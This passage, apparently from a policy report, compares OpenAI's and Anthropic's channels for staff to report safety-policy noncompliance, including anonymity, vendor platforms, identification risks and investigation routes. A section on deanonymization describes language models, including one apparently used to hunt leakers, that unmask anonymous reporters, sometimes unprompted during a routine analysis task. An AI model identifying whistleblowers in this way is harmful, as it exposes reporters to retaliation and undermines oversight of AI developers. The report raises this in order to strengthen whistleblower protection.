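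The remaining firm commitments are mostly about procedure and disclosure. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months, and to disclose every redaction in the public version. It also promises to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. Employees can check the first two commitments against a date or a document, but the third requires more judgment because the specific safeguards may change.

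Some of the firm commitments also depend on Anthropic's own conclusions. The company must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it *determines* is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it never reaches that conclusion, this requirement doesn't apply. An employee could argue that the company had judged the model wrongly, but the RSO, who receives reports, also decides what the policy means when that is a judgment call.

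The four shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 show how much this has changed. Besides the late evaluations and weak testing techniques, Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without updating the policy, though it considered the wording ambiguous about whether it had to. It had also not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the required safety margin, a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. None of the four would clearly breach version 3.4, which sets no interval for evaluations and specifies neither particular tests nor a numerical margin.

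Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. That is a good argument about safety policy, but the change makes the reporting channel less useful because staff now have fewer specific promises to compare with what the company does.

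### Informal outreach and formal reports

In February 2026, Anthropic added informal outreach, a route for inquiries that is separate from formal reporting. Only a formal report starts an investigation. An employee might use informal outreach to ask whether a missed Roadmap goal counts as noncompliance.

The likely reason is that the RSP requires Anthropic to investigate a formal report promptly, document the report and the findings, and cover it in a quarterly update to the board, even if the allegation is unfounded. Doing all that for every question about the policy's meaning would waste investigators' time, and employees might stop asking. The informal route is also more useful now that the RSP mixes firm commitments with goals and recommendations.

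However, a serious concern could end at the informal stage. A colleague might wrongly reassure the employee, and the RSP does not require anyone to record the exchange or tell the board about it. An employee who asks a colleague in person also gives up their anonymity. An employee who wants the company to investigate has to file a formal report, either anonymously or under their own name.

OpenAI has no equivalent distinction. It tells staff to report a matter even if they are unsure whether it is Misconduct. But a report about the Preparedness Framework filed through the Integrity Line may not get a formal investigation if OpenAI classifies the matter as an AI Safety Concern. Under Anthropic's written policy, a formal report of RSP noncompliance always leads to a formal investigation.

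### Who may report

Anyone who is not a covered employee under SB 53 depends on what the companies offer.

| Potential reporter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes | Yes |
| Board members | Not named, except where EU law requires it | Yes |
| Contractors | Yes, but sometimes through their own employer first | Unclear |
| Outside evaluators | Probably, if they provide services to OpenAI | Apparently |
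| Former staff | Only where EU law requires it | Unclear, though they can reach the reporting platform |

OpenAI applies its policy to employees, agents, interns, its extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. It asks members of the extended workforce to report concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor who thinks an OpenAI team skipped a safety test can therefore report it directly to OpenAI.

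This list does not include former employees. An appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees extends the policy's protections to former employees where the law requires it, and to job applicants, shareholders and several other groups. The policy gives no equivalent assurance to a researcher who has left the San Francisco office.

Anthropic wrote its December 2025 policy for employees and board members. AIWI concluded that it also seemed to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate models, but could not establish exactly how it applied to them or to the extended workforce. In its RSP, Anthropic promises a reporting process to "Anthropic staff", but that wording does not make clear whether these groups are included. Evaluators would be useful reporters because an outside group that expected to test a model would know if the company launched it before the test.

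People also need enough information to recognize a breach. Until July 2026, the RSP required Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. It expects employees who have read the full report to raise concerns if the public version omits too much, and the change could leave fewer people able to do so.

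### Good faith and technical detail

OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention. It treats knowingly false or misleading reports as bad faith and does not protect them. As under SB 53, someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could go unprotected because their belief may not be reasonable.

In the RSP, Anthropic promises to protect people who report potential noncompliance and does not specify what they must believe to qualify. An employee can also use the informal route to check a weak suspicion before making a formal allegation.

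A report about a safety test may include confidential details of the model or the results. OpenAI sets no specific limit on technical detail and warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. But it lists mishandling restricted data as Misconduct, along with taking documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". It makes no express exception for files sent through the Integrity Line. Staff have reason to be careful, given the dismissals Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

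Anthropic's reporting platform lets people attach documents, but an outside company, NAVEX, runs it. Anthropic restricts some risk information even among its own staff, so attaching a document could disclose restricted information to NAVEX. A reporter can often avoid this by naming the requirement, the test and the launch date, and explaining where investigators can find the records.

### A skipped evaluation

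Suppose an engineer finds that their company launched a model with no results on file for a required evaluation. The engineer believes somebody skipped the test but does not know why.

At OpenAI, this looks like an AI Safety Concern because it matches two examples of such concerns, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. The Compliance team would ask subject experts whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The team might conclude that it was a business or policy decision involving the appropriate people, and take the matter no further.

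If the engineer has also seen a message in which a manager acknowledges the requirement and tells the team to skip the test to meet the launch date, that suggests an intentional violation, which is Misconduct. The missing test and the risk to the public are the same as before, but an investigator would now collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone had broken a policy.

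Most employees who notice a missing test will not have seen such a message. An investigation could uncover one, but under OpenAI's categories someone has to form a view about intent before deciding whether to investigate. A documented decision to skip the test makes classification even harder, because it is good evidence both that the breach was intentional and that the company made a considered business decision. The engineer should therefore describe the skipped test as a possible policy violation and include anything that suggests people knew about the requirement. If the test was also part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the report should mention the possible violation of law.

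At Anthropic, the motive matters less than which document required the test:

- **The compliance framework:** the skipped test may violate SB 53, but it belongs under the broader policy unless it also breaches the RSP.
- **An internal launch checklist:** the broader policy again applies, and there may be no violation of law.
- **The RSP:** the engineer can use the dedicated process, but has to find a commitment that covers the test.

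That last task is difficult under version 3.4. The RSP requires Anthropic to document evaluations and their results in its Risk Reports but does not name a test that every model must pass before launch. Anthropic also promises to keep following the risk mitigations described in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It could argue that this promise does not cover evaluations, because they measure risk rather than mitigate it. Even if the promise did cover them, skipping the test would not necessarily breach it, because Anthropic could disclose the deviation in its next Risk Report, perhaps months later.

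The engineer would have had a clearer case under version 2.0 of the RSP, which called for a comprehensive assessment at set intervals. Today they might start by asking informally which document required the test. But they can file a formal report before settling that question, since the RSP process accepts reports of *potential* noncompliance. Anthropic would then have to investigate, even if it eventually found that the RSP had not required the test.

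### Narrow and broad channels

A narrow channel can send reports to people who understand the subject. OpenAI says that resolving safety concerns can require a lot of context, and the staff who handle harassment complaints may not know whether a missing evaluation matters. The company can also promise to investigate every report to a narrow channel, because each one alleges a breach of one policy. That promise would be harder to make for every worry about a model's behavior.

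Before using a narrow channel, employees have to decide whether their concern qualifies, and the answer can change when the company rewrites its policy. Anthropic's channel accepts fewer kinds of complaint now than it did under version 2.2 of its policy, even though the company has added ways to report. With a broad channel, an employee who suspects both a skipped test and a false statement to regulators can put them in one report and leave the company to classify them.

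The main weakness of a broad channel is that the company controls that classification. A general channel may also depend on staff whose job is to defend the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argued in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would also have to respond on the company's behalf. OpenAI's January 2026 policy makes Compliance responsible for the Integrity Line and lists Legal as a separate place to report Misconduct.

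A broad policy can also leave staff unsure whether it covers AI safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a nonprofit's survey of AI companies, Google cited its public code of conduct and several internal policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) assesses whether policies explicitly protect reports of a company breaching its safety framework, suppressing evaluation results or deceiving outside evaluators. OpenAI's policy is broad but names the Preparedness Framework, so employees can see that they can report a breach of it.

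A company could combine the two approaches by accepting all concerns through one channel, sending safety reports to specialists, and investigating any credible report that it broke a written safety commitment, even unintentionally. OpenAI already has a single channel, and Anthropic has promised to investigate reports of RSP noncompliance regardless of intent.

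## How anonymity is kept and how it can fail

OpenAI and Anthropic both take anonymous reports through an outside vendor. OpenAI's Integrity Line runs on software of the same name from EQS, a German compliance-software company. Anthropic was using NAVEX, an American vendor, when AIWI reviewed its policy in December 2025. A vendor can hide the device and internet connection that a report came from, but it can do much less to hide identifying details in the report itself, and a colleague may recognize the author from just one.

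### Filing a report

In 2024 an Anthropic employee described the company's reporting process in a public forum discussion. The employee had not filed a report and would normally raise a concern openly, but had clicked through the steps as far as the text box.

The employee had forgotten the name of the internal short link to the channel and found it by searching the company's other RSP links. The short link led to a two-page policy containing a link to the outside reporting platform. Anyone can open the platform link, so an employee can use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. The employee would then have described the concern, attached any documents, and received a random password for logging in again later.

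NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions* for users of its EthicsPoint platform explains that each report gets a random number, called a report key, and that the reporter chooses a password. With both, the reporter can return online or by phone to add details and answer the company's questions. Someone who loses either one has to file a new report and mention the old one. An ordinary password reset would need an email address or phone number, which an anonymous reporter has not given.

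EQS works similarly. GARDP, an antibiotics nonprofit that uses the platform, explains that EQS's server sends each report to the organization's case managers, who open it first and pass it to investigators. The reporter and the case manager then exchange messages through a password-protected inbox on the same server. OpenAI may use the Integrity Line to ask an anonymous reporter for more information or a meeting, and the reporter can refuse.

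A company can also use this inbox to deliver the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The reporter has to log in to read them, and each visit carries the same risks as the first. Someone who files from home but checks for replies on a work laptop loses much of the benefit of filing from home.

Reporters can also phone. A NAVEX interviewer asks for the same information as the web form and types the answers into the platform. The interviewer hears the reporter's voice, but the company receives a written report, partly in the interviewer's words.

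### What the vendor and the company can see

| Party | What it can see | What it should not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | At NAVEX, at least the reports taken by phone; EQS says it cannot read any | The reporter's name, unless the reporter gives it |
| Case manager | The report, its attachments and the messages | The reporter's connection data |
| Investigator | Whatever the case manager shares, plus the company's own records | The reporter's connection data |
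| Company IT staff | Possibly, visits to the reporting site from work devices or networks | The text of the report |

A web server needs a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to send a page back, so the vendors' promises are about what they store. NAVEX says it keeps no connection logs containing IP addresses. EQS's *Give your people a safe way to speak up* says the company's platform stores neither the IP address nor a device fingerprint, a profile of settings that can identify a particular device. Germany's anti-doping agency, NADA, is another EQS client. Its privacy notice, *Speak up*, adds that the site uses a single cookie, which contains only a session number and expires when the session ends.

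EQS also says it encrypts reports and can "at no time" access its clients' data. But it offers AI tools that translate reports, judge their severity and route them to investigators, and these tools need readable text at some stage. EQS therefore probably means that its staff cannot read reports, even when its software processes them in readable form. NAVEX makes no equivalent claim in its FAQ, and such a claim would be implausible for reports that its own interviewers type.

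Inside the company, the case manager sees the whole report. EQS lets clients restrict each caseworker to particular countries and types of case. NAVEX says its system is designed to stop people accused in a report from seeing it, though this presumably depends on the reporter naming them and the client setting up report routing correctly.

The investigator may see less of the report than the case manager but usually knows more about its background, including who attended a meeting, opened a document or argued against a decision. This knowledge helps the investigator check the allegation and also work out who made it.

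### Testing the anonymity claims

OpenAI tells staff that when they report anonymously through the Integrity Line, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity." Metadata here means information about the submission, such as the IP address, rather than its text. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI cannot retrieve connection data that EQS never stored. But it covers only metadata, and a reporter could be identified in other ways.

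An employer could identify a reporter from its own log of the websites each computer visits. EthicsPoint's help page addresses this concern with a statement that EthicsPoint keeps no logs of IP addresses, but the employer may still keep its own. Encryption normally hides the text typed into a website, but whoever runs the network may still see the site's name. OpenAI's reporting address includes the company's name, so a visit would be easy to recognize. If only one work laptop connected to the site in the hour before a report arrived, the company could identify the likely reporter without any data from EQS.

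Internal short links can create another record because they run on company systems, which could log who follows them. Searching for the word "noncompliance" might also leave a trace. Both companies have now published their policies, so staff can read them at home and reach the reporting site from there. NAVEX suggests using a computer outside work. It says that fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours, but people who report outside those hours may still be using work devices.

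Attachments can also identify a reporter, because a document can contain its author's name, its editing history or a mark unique to one person's copy. The vendors' promises about connection data do not clearly cover information inside an uploaded file.

Reporters cannot fully check the vendors' promises. They can see that the form requires no account and can inspect the cookies in their browser, but they cannot see what the server records. EQS cites an audit of its data protection by the accounting firm PwC and regular penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into the system. These are better evidence than an unsupported promise, but they fall short of the verifiable anonymity that the Right to Warn signers requested.

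#### OpenAI's deleted promise

In its October 2024 policy, OpenAI prohibited its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The January 2026 policy does not contain that prohibition. It instead has the statement about metadata and a promise to respect requests for anonymity when people report AI safety concerns.

Unlike a promise, a technical limit works even against someone who would break the rules. But the old rule covered every method of identification, including comparing writing styles or asking around the office, while the new statement covers only metadata. A promise to respect anonymity could reasonably mean that nobody will try to identify the reporter, but it is less explicit than the old rule and appears only in the part of the policy on safety concerns.

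OpenAI makes a stronger commitment in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. Unless the law requires it or the reporter consents, OpenAI promises not to share the reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, with anyone except authorized staff. This limits who may learn the reporter's identity but does not stop authorized staff from working it out. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

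SB 53 has no express ban that would replace OpenAI's old rule. The vendor EthicsPoint says it is contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity, but that commitment does not bind the employer that reads the report.

#### Email and managers

The vendor's protections do not apply when someone reports by email or through a manager. A message from a work account carries the sender's name, and the company's mail system usually keeps a copy. A new personal account would hide the name, but the reporter would have to trust the email provider and avoid work devices.

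A manager who hears a concern in person knows who raised it, so the report can be confidential but not anonymous. OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, so more people may soon learn the name. Even if the manager withholds it, the next recipient knows which manager passed on the concern and can guess that it came from that manager's team. The employee cannot regain anonymity by later filing the same allegation through the Integrity Line, because the manager will recognize it.

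### The anonymity set

NAVEX warns reporters not to identify themselves by accident, for example by mentioning that they sit next to a named colleague or have worked somewhere for 33 years. Reporters can easily leave out details like these, but it is harder to leave out the facts that make an allegation credible, and those facts can identify the reporter when only a few people know them.

The anonymity set is the group of people who could have written a report, given what it reveals. For example, sixty people might know about an evaluation that a company skipped before launching a model. If one of them reports the skipped evaluation without revealing anything more, and the recipient has no reason to suspect one person over another, a guess at the author has a 1/60 chance of being right.

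Suppose any of 60 people could have written a report, so a random guess at the reporter's identity has a 1/60 chance of being right. If the report includes a remark from a planning meeting that only 12 of them attended, the chance rises to 1/12. If it also quotes a document that only four of those 12 had, the chance rises to 1/4. Together, the two details make a correct guess 15 times as likely, even though the report contains no name and the vendor has stored no connection data.

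The people who could have written a report are rarely equally likely to have done so. Suppose there are four such people, and one had already objected to skipping the evaluation. The recipient might judge that person five times as likely to have written the report as each of the other three. The probability that the objector wrote it is then 5/(5+1+1+1), or 62.5%, and the probability for each of the others is 12.5%.

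The objection would matter much less if the report had left out the meeting and the document. With all 60 people still in the set, the objector would have a weight of 5 and the other 59 a weight of 1 each, so the probability that the objector was the reporter would be 5/64, or about 8%.

Companies make this problem worse when they ask staff to raise concerns openly first, as OpenAI does for most safety concerns. An employee who does so without resolving the concern becomes the obvious suspect when an anonymous report arrives. But in the example, a recipient who accused the objector would be wrong three times in eight, and might punish someone who had reported nothing. Whoever wrote the report might not be among the four, since one of them could have shown the document to a colleague.

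In 2024, an Anthropic employee was asked about reports that only one person could have made, and replied that the company could do little beyond its strong commitments not to retaliate. The same limit applies to any company's channel. If only four people could have made a report, reporting software cannot enlarge that group.

#### Restricting who can report

SB 53 guarantees an anonymous channel only to covered employees. If a company let only those employees use its channel, anyone reading a report would know that a covered employee had written it.

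Suppose 20 of the 60 people in the example are covered employees, including two of the four who had the document. If only covered employees could use the channel, the chance of correctly guessing who wrote a report without the identifying details would rise from 1/60 to 1/20. For a report quoting the document, the chance would be 1/2, and if one of the two was the earlier objector, the probability that this person wrote it would be 5/6. The company would also have to keep everyone else out, and checking reporters' jobs or making them log in could reveal who they were.

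Covered employees who report anonymously are harder to identify when other groups could plausibly have used the same channel. OpenAI accepts anonymous reports from all its personnel. Anthropic's form is on a public site, so in practice people outside the intended group can open it too. Developers therefore have a reason to open their channels to contractors and former staff, even if those groups seldom use them.

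Restricting access to information also shrinks the set of people who could have made a report. Someone who reports that the public version of an Anthropic Risk Report leaves out an important finding may reveal that they have read the full version, which the company has to share with only 200 employees. That is still a large group, but it would shrink quickly if the reporter also mentioned a meeting.

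### Identifying an author from the text

Language models can help a company narrow the set of suspects further, either by comparing the report with samples of each suspect's writing or by picking out clues in its contents. An AI developer is well placed to do this because it has its employees' messages, documents and code, as well as capable models. Researchers have tested such methods on several kinds of text, but none of the experiments described here used workplace reports.

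*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the author of a scientific paper from its title and abstract. It used more than 12,000 papers and gave the models five possible authors for each, including the real one. When the other four were experts in the same field, the best model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Twenty researchers who tried five papers each were right only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, so random guessing is the more useful comparison.

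The results were weaker when the candidates were harder to tell apart. With a second method of choosing experts, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the real author about 51% of the time. A random shortlist of that length would have included the author about 56% of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than chance. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, a shortlist of fewer than two names included the author 84% of the time. Colleagues who all know about the same skipped test are more like the experts in one field. However, the models were older open ones, and current models may do better.

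*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, cites an experiment in which a model scored higher. Given one writing sample from each of ten authors, it attributed film reviews and blog posts with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But bloggers choose their own subjects, which a model can use as clues. Subject matter wouldn't help it tell apart four colleagues reporting the same skipped evaluation.

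Anonymity also depends on the size of the group a reporter could belong to. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether an AI provider could link anonymous chatbot conversations to the people who wrote them. Among about 30 people who used a chatbot for coding, the method identified 50–75% in at least one of their conversations. In groups of roughly 500 to 1,500 general users, it identified no more than 10%. The group of 30 is closer in size to an engineering team, but the method had several chances to identify each person with several conversations. It would have only one chance to identify someone who files a single report.

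*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes identifying people more by the facts in their posts than by their writing style. The researchers collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to identify than those who try to stay anonymous.

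One study measured how the amount of information affects identification by matching the film discussions of the same Reddit users in different communities. With the method set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A short report gives a model less information than years of forum posts, but an employer starts with a few dozen suspects instead of thousands of strangers.

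#### Combining weak clues

These results suggest that a short report about one technical event would often be hard to attribute from its wording alone, but an investigator could combine the wording with other evidence. In the earlier example, the objector had a probability of 5/8. If a comparison of writing styles favored that person by a factor of two over each of the others, the weights would become 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the probability would rise to 10/13, or about 77%. A method too unreliable to identify an author in a large company could therefore still make one of four people look like the author.

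A model can also pick the wrong person with apparent confidence. *AIDBench* (2024), a test of authorship identification, separates cases where the author is certain to be on the list of suspects from cases where the author may be missing from it. A company investigating an anonymous report usually can't be certain that its list includes the author, but it may act as if it were. If the company asks a model which of four employees wrote the report, the model may choose one even if a fifth person wrote it.

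Reporters can also be identified by accident. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes research showing that a model can infer who someone is while doing a harmless analytical task, without being told to identify anyone. If an investigator asked an AI assistant with access to company files to check the facts in a report, the assistant might therefore also name a likely author. In that case, the company could not protect reporters' anonymity just by not searching for their names.

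#### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

OpenAI has reportedly used AI to find employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, a February 2026 summary of reporting by The Information, the company's security team gives published news stories to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system finds files or conversations containing the leaked information and shows who had access to them.

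This account rests on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. The Decoder does not report that OpenAI has used the system on Integrity Line reports. But as described, the system automates the narrowing in the earlier example, from everyone who knew about an evaluation to the few people with a particular document, without needing to analyze writing style. It could do the same with an anonymous report if someone pasted one in. OpenAI's 2024 policy would have forbidden staff from doing that to identify a reporter.

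### Defenses and their costs

Some precautions help protect a reporter's anonymity without hindering the investigation. A reporter can read the published policy at home, use a personal device away from the company's network, and store the login details somewhere other than a work account. Using a public network also makes the reporter less dependent on the vendor's promise to discard IP addresses.

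Leaving out details better protects the reporter but can weaken the case or make the report too vague for OpenAI to investigate. In the example, the reporter could name the model, the required evaluation and the launch date, all of which 60 people knew, and omit the meeting and the document. An investigator could still discover that no results existed. But without the remark from the meeting, it might be impossible to show that anyone skipped the test on purpose, and OpenAI's decision whether to open a formal investigation can depend on intent.

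The inbox lets a reporter compromise by starting with facts that many people know and adding others only if the investigator asks. Before adding each one, the reporter can consider how many colleagues also know it. This takes longer and works only if both sides keep checking for messages. Waiting until more people have heard about a problem also enlarges the anonymity set, but a report about a skipped test is much less useful after the launch.

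The reporter can describe where to find a file instead of attaching it. This avoids sending any information hidden in the file, but someone could alter or delete the original before the investigator finds it. Retyping a passage removes the file's metadata but not any distinctive wording that appears in only one person's copy.

A reporter can also disguise their writing. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested ways of cleaning sensitive text and found that removing names and job titles is not enough. Stronger protection made the text substantially less useful for other tasks. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a more targeted approach that uses an AI agent to find details that could identify a person, then rewrites the text to hide them. In a noncompliance report, some of those details may be the evidence. A model might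 replace the name of an evaluation with a general phrase, leaving the investigator unsure which test the company had skipped.

This method carries an additional risk for staff at AI companies. An OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT to disguise a report about OpenAI would be sending the draft to OpenAI, possibly from an account in their own name. Running an open-weight model on a personal computer would avoid this. Phoning the hotline might also avoid it, since the interviewer would type the report and remove some of the reporter's style. However, an interviewer who does not know the subject could get technical details wrong.

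The company can take on some of this burden itself. A case manager could pass on a neutral summary instead of the original report, although the investigator might then miss something important in the original wording. Investigators could check every evaluation for a launch, or interview all 60 people instead of only the four who had the document. That would take more time and tell more people about the investigation, but the questions would not reveal which document the reporter had seen. A company could also ban attempts to identify anonymous reporters and keep their reports out of AI tools that can search staff messages. The ban would hardly hinder investigations, because investigators can test whether an evaluation took place without knowing who reported it.

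## Who receives a report and what happens to it

An investigator may have a stake in the outcome of a case even without knowing who reported it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own staff open each report, classify it and choose which senior people to tell. Both companies have recently given this work to compliance teams, but executives still have a large role in what happens next.

### Anthropic's recipients

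In 2024, reports about Anthropic's RSP went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Sam McCandlish. An employee who did not trust him with a report could send it to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled such cases. She was also Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario Amodei was its chief executive. When a commenter in a public forum asked for a board contact other than the two Amodeis, an Anthropic employee promised to suggest one, but added that they would be comfortable raising a concern with either Amodei in person.

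By December 2025, a case manager from the RSP operations staff or Legal read each report first, then sent it to the RSO, or to the president if the report was about the RSO. AIWI identified the RSO at that time as Jared Kaplan, who, like McCandlish, is a co-founder. Daniela Amodei was still president, so she remained the alternative recipient.

Either kind of case manager could have a conflict of interest. Someone in RSP operations might have worked on the process a report criticized, and a company lawyer's duty is to the company. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team has handled incoming reports instead. Someone filing a report can also name a senior leader other than the RSO to receive it.

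In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly commits to giving staff more than one choice of recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy's governance section lists the RSO's duties but does not name the officer. Jared Kaplan is the last person known to have held the role.

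The choice of recipient matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and interprets the policy. Suppose an employee reports that Anthropic released a model without a risk analysis that the policy required. The report may not name anyone, but the RSO probably approved the release and would also decide whether the policy required the analysis.

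It is unclear whether Anthropic would treat this as a report about the RSO's conduct. If so, a board member would receive the report. Otherwise it could go to the RSO alone, unless the employee had chosen someone else. An employee in this position would be safer picking another recipient or mentioning the RSO's approval explicitly.

### Anthropic's investigations and board updates

Anthropic promises to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an investigation substantiates a report. The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate promptly but sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing the investigation.

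The board gets a quarterly update on all reports of potential noncompliance, including those that investigators found to be wrong. Directors can then ask why investigators rejected an allegation. If management reported only confirmed cases, it could hide a serious complaint from the board by finding it unsubstantiated.

Anthropic must notify the board before the next quarterly update if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. A confirmed report that the company published a document two weeks late would probably wait for the update, because the delay created little danger. A grave allegation would also wait if investigators had not yet confirmed it.

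Suppose the board gets its update on January 3, and two days later an employee reports that a new model lacks its promised safeguards against biological misuse. If the investigation takes two months, Anthropic has no duty under the RSP to tell the board before early March. Customers could be using the model throughout that time. If the RSP instead required Anthropic to tell the board about any allegation that would be serious if true, the directors would hear sooner, but they would also hear about more false alarms.

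Anthropic may also tell the public about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it does not promise to. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. A reviewer with access to the case files could check that each report had a documented finding and appeared in a board update. The review covers only procedure, so it would not determine whether the investigators' findings were correct.

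### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and tracks the concerns that arrive through it. What happens next depends on whether the team treats a report as Misconduct or as an AI Safety Concern. The January 2026 policy from OpenAI sets out a different procedure for each:

| Stage | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No stated time |
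| Conflict-of-interest check | Before OpenAI assigns the report | None stated |
| Who handles it | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Updates | Within 30 days, and again when the case closes | When the review ends |
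| Possible board recipient | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Later check on the reporter | Possible in some cases, 30–45 days after closing | None stated |

#### Misconduct

A Misconduct investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as HR, and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action."

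OpenAI does not explain what happens if the manager disagrees with the investigator. This matters most when the accused person acted in the manager's interest. If a team leader skipped a safety test to meet a launch date, the appropriate manager could be the executive who set the date. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a report, but it does not mention checking again before the investigator takes the findings to a manager, when the investigator may know about conflicts that nobody could have seen at the start.

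OpenAI promises an update within 30 days of the initial report unless there are extenuating circumstances. This is a clear improvement for anonymous reporters, because under its 2024 policy OpenAI told only people who gave their names that they might get feedback, case by case.

The later check is meant to find out whether the reporter needs support or has suffered retaliation. OpenAI says only that it "may" make contact, and only for certain kinds of complaint, including retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. An engineer who reported a deliberately skipped safety test might therefore never get a check, even though the report could have angered the engineer's managers.

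OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee about a Misconduct report, depending on how serious the allegation is. In 2024 it described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to that committee. It did not name the categories, but the older wording suggested that some reports went to directors automatically. The current wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever handles the report.

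#### AI safety concerns

The Compliance team and subject experts may conclude that the right people are already dealing with an AI Safety Concern, or they may escalate it to one of three recipients:

- senior leadership;
- the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders on severe risks under the Preparedness Framework;
- the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board.

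OpenAI does not say which concerns should go to which recipient, and an employee cannot require the Compliance team to send a concern to the board.

The review is still better than the 2024 procedure in one respect. Compliance now tracks concerns about business or policy decisions, including research plans and product launches, and can take them to someone more senior. OpenAI used to refer these concerns to the teams responsible for the subject, so an employee's concern about a launch could have gone to the team planning it.

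But the revision also moved some reports out of the investigation route. The 2024 policy's examples included any violation of company policy on safe AI development, testing or use. Under the newer test of intent, an accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework that might have led to an investigation in 2024 would now usually get a review instead.

### OpenAI's reason for not investigating safety concerns

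OpenAI says the safety process is meant to help the company make the best safety decisions by giving staff more ways to offer input, so it is not a formal investigation. It adds that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that resolving a concern often takes a lot of context.

This makes sense for many disputes. Two researchers might disagree about whether a filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests is good enough for a launch. Neither has broken a rule, and an investigator trained to look for misconduct could not settle the question. Colleagues may also speak more freely when nobody is deciding whom to discipline.

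The reasoning is much weaker when a report concerns a fact, such as whether OpenAI ran a test that its framework requires before launch. Finding out may take technical knowledge, but it also takes reviewing records and interviewing people, which OpenAI promises to do only for Misconduct. Blame-free inquiries can use the same methods. Aviation accident investigators, for example, collect flight data and interview crews without trying to establish who is legally at fault.

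The review's central question also gives odd results when a company has broken its own policy. If executives approved a launch because they wrongly believed the test had taken place, they lacked important information, so the review should find a problem and escalate it. If they knew nobody had run the test and launched anyway, their conduct was worse, but the review could end without further action because the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance could reclassify the matter as an intentional violation only if the reviewers recognized it as one.

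Anthropic promises to investigate all formal reports of noncompliance with its RSP, even though many disputes about the RSP are about what the policy means. This is evidence that a company can investigate reports that require technical judgment. OpenAI could do the same for reports about the Preparedness Framework and keep the lighter review for other safety concerns.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

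The most detailed outside assessment so far is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published about two weeks after the revised policy's date. AIWI had begun by comparing the 2024 version with the EU's Whistleblower Directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization. It also checked OpenAI's statements against data from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

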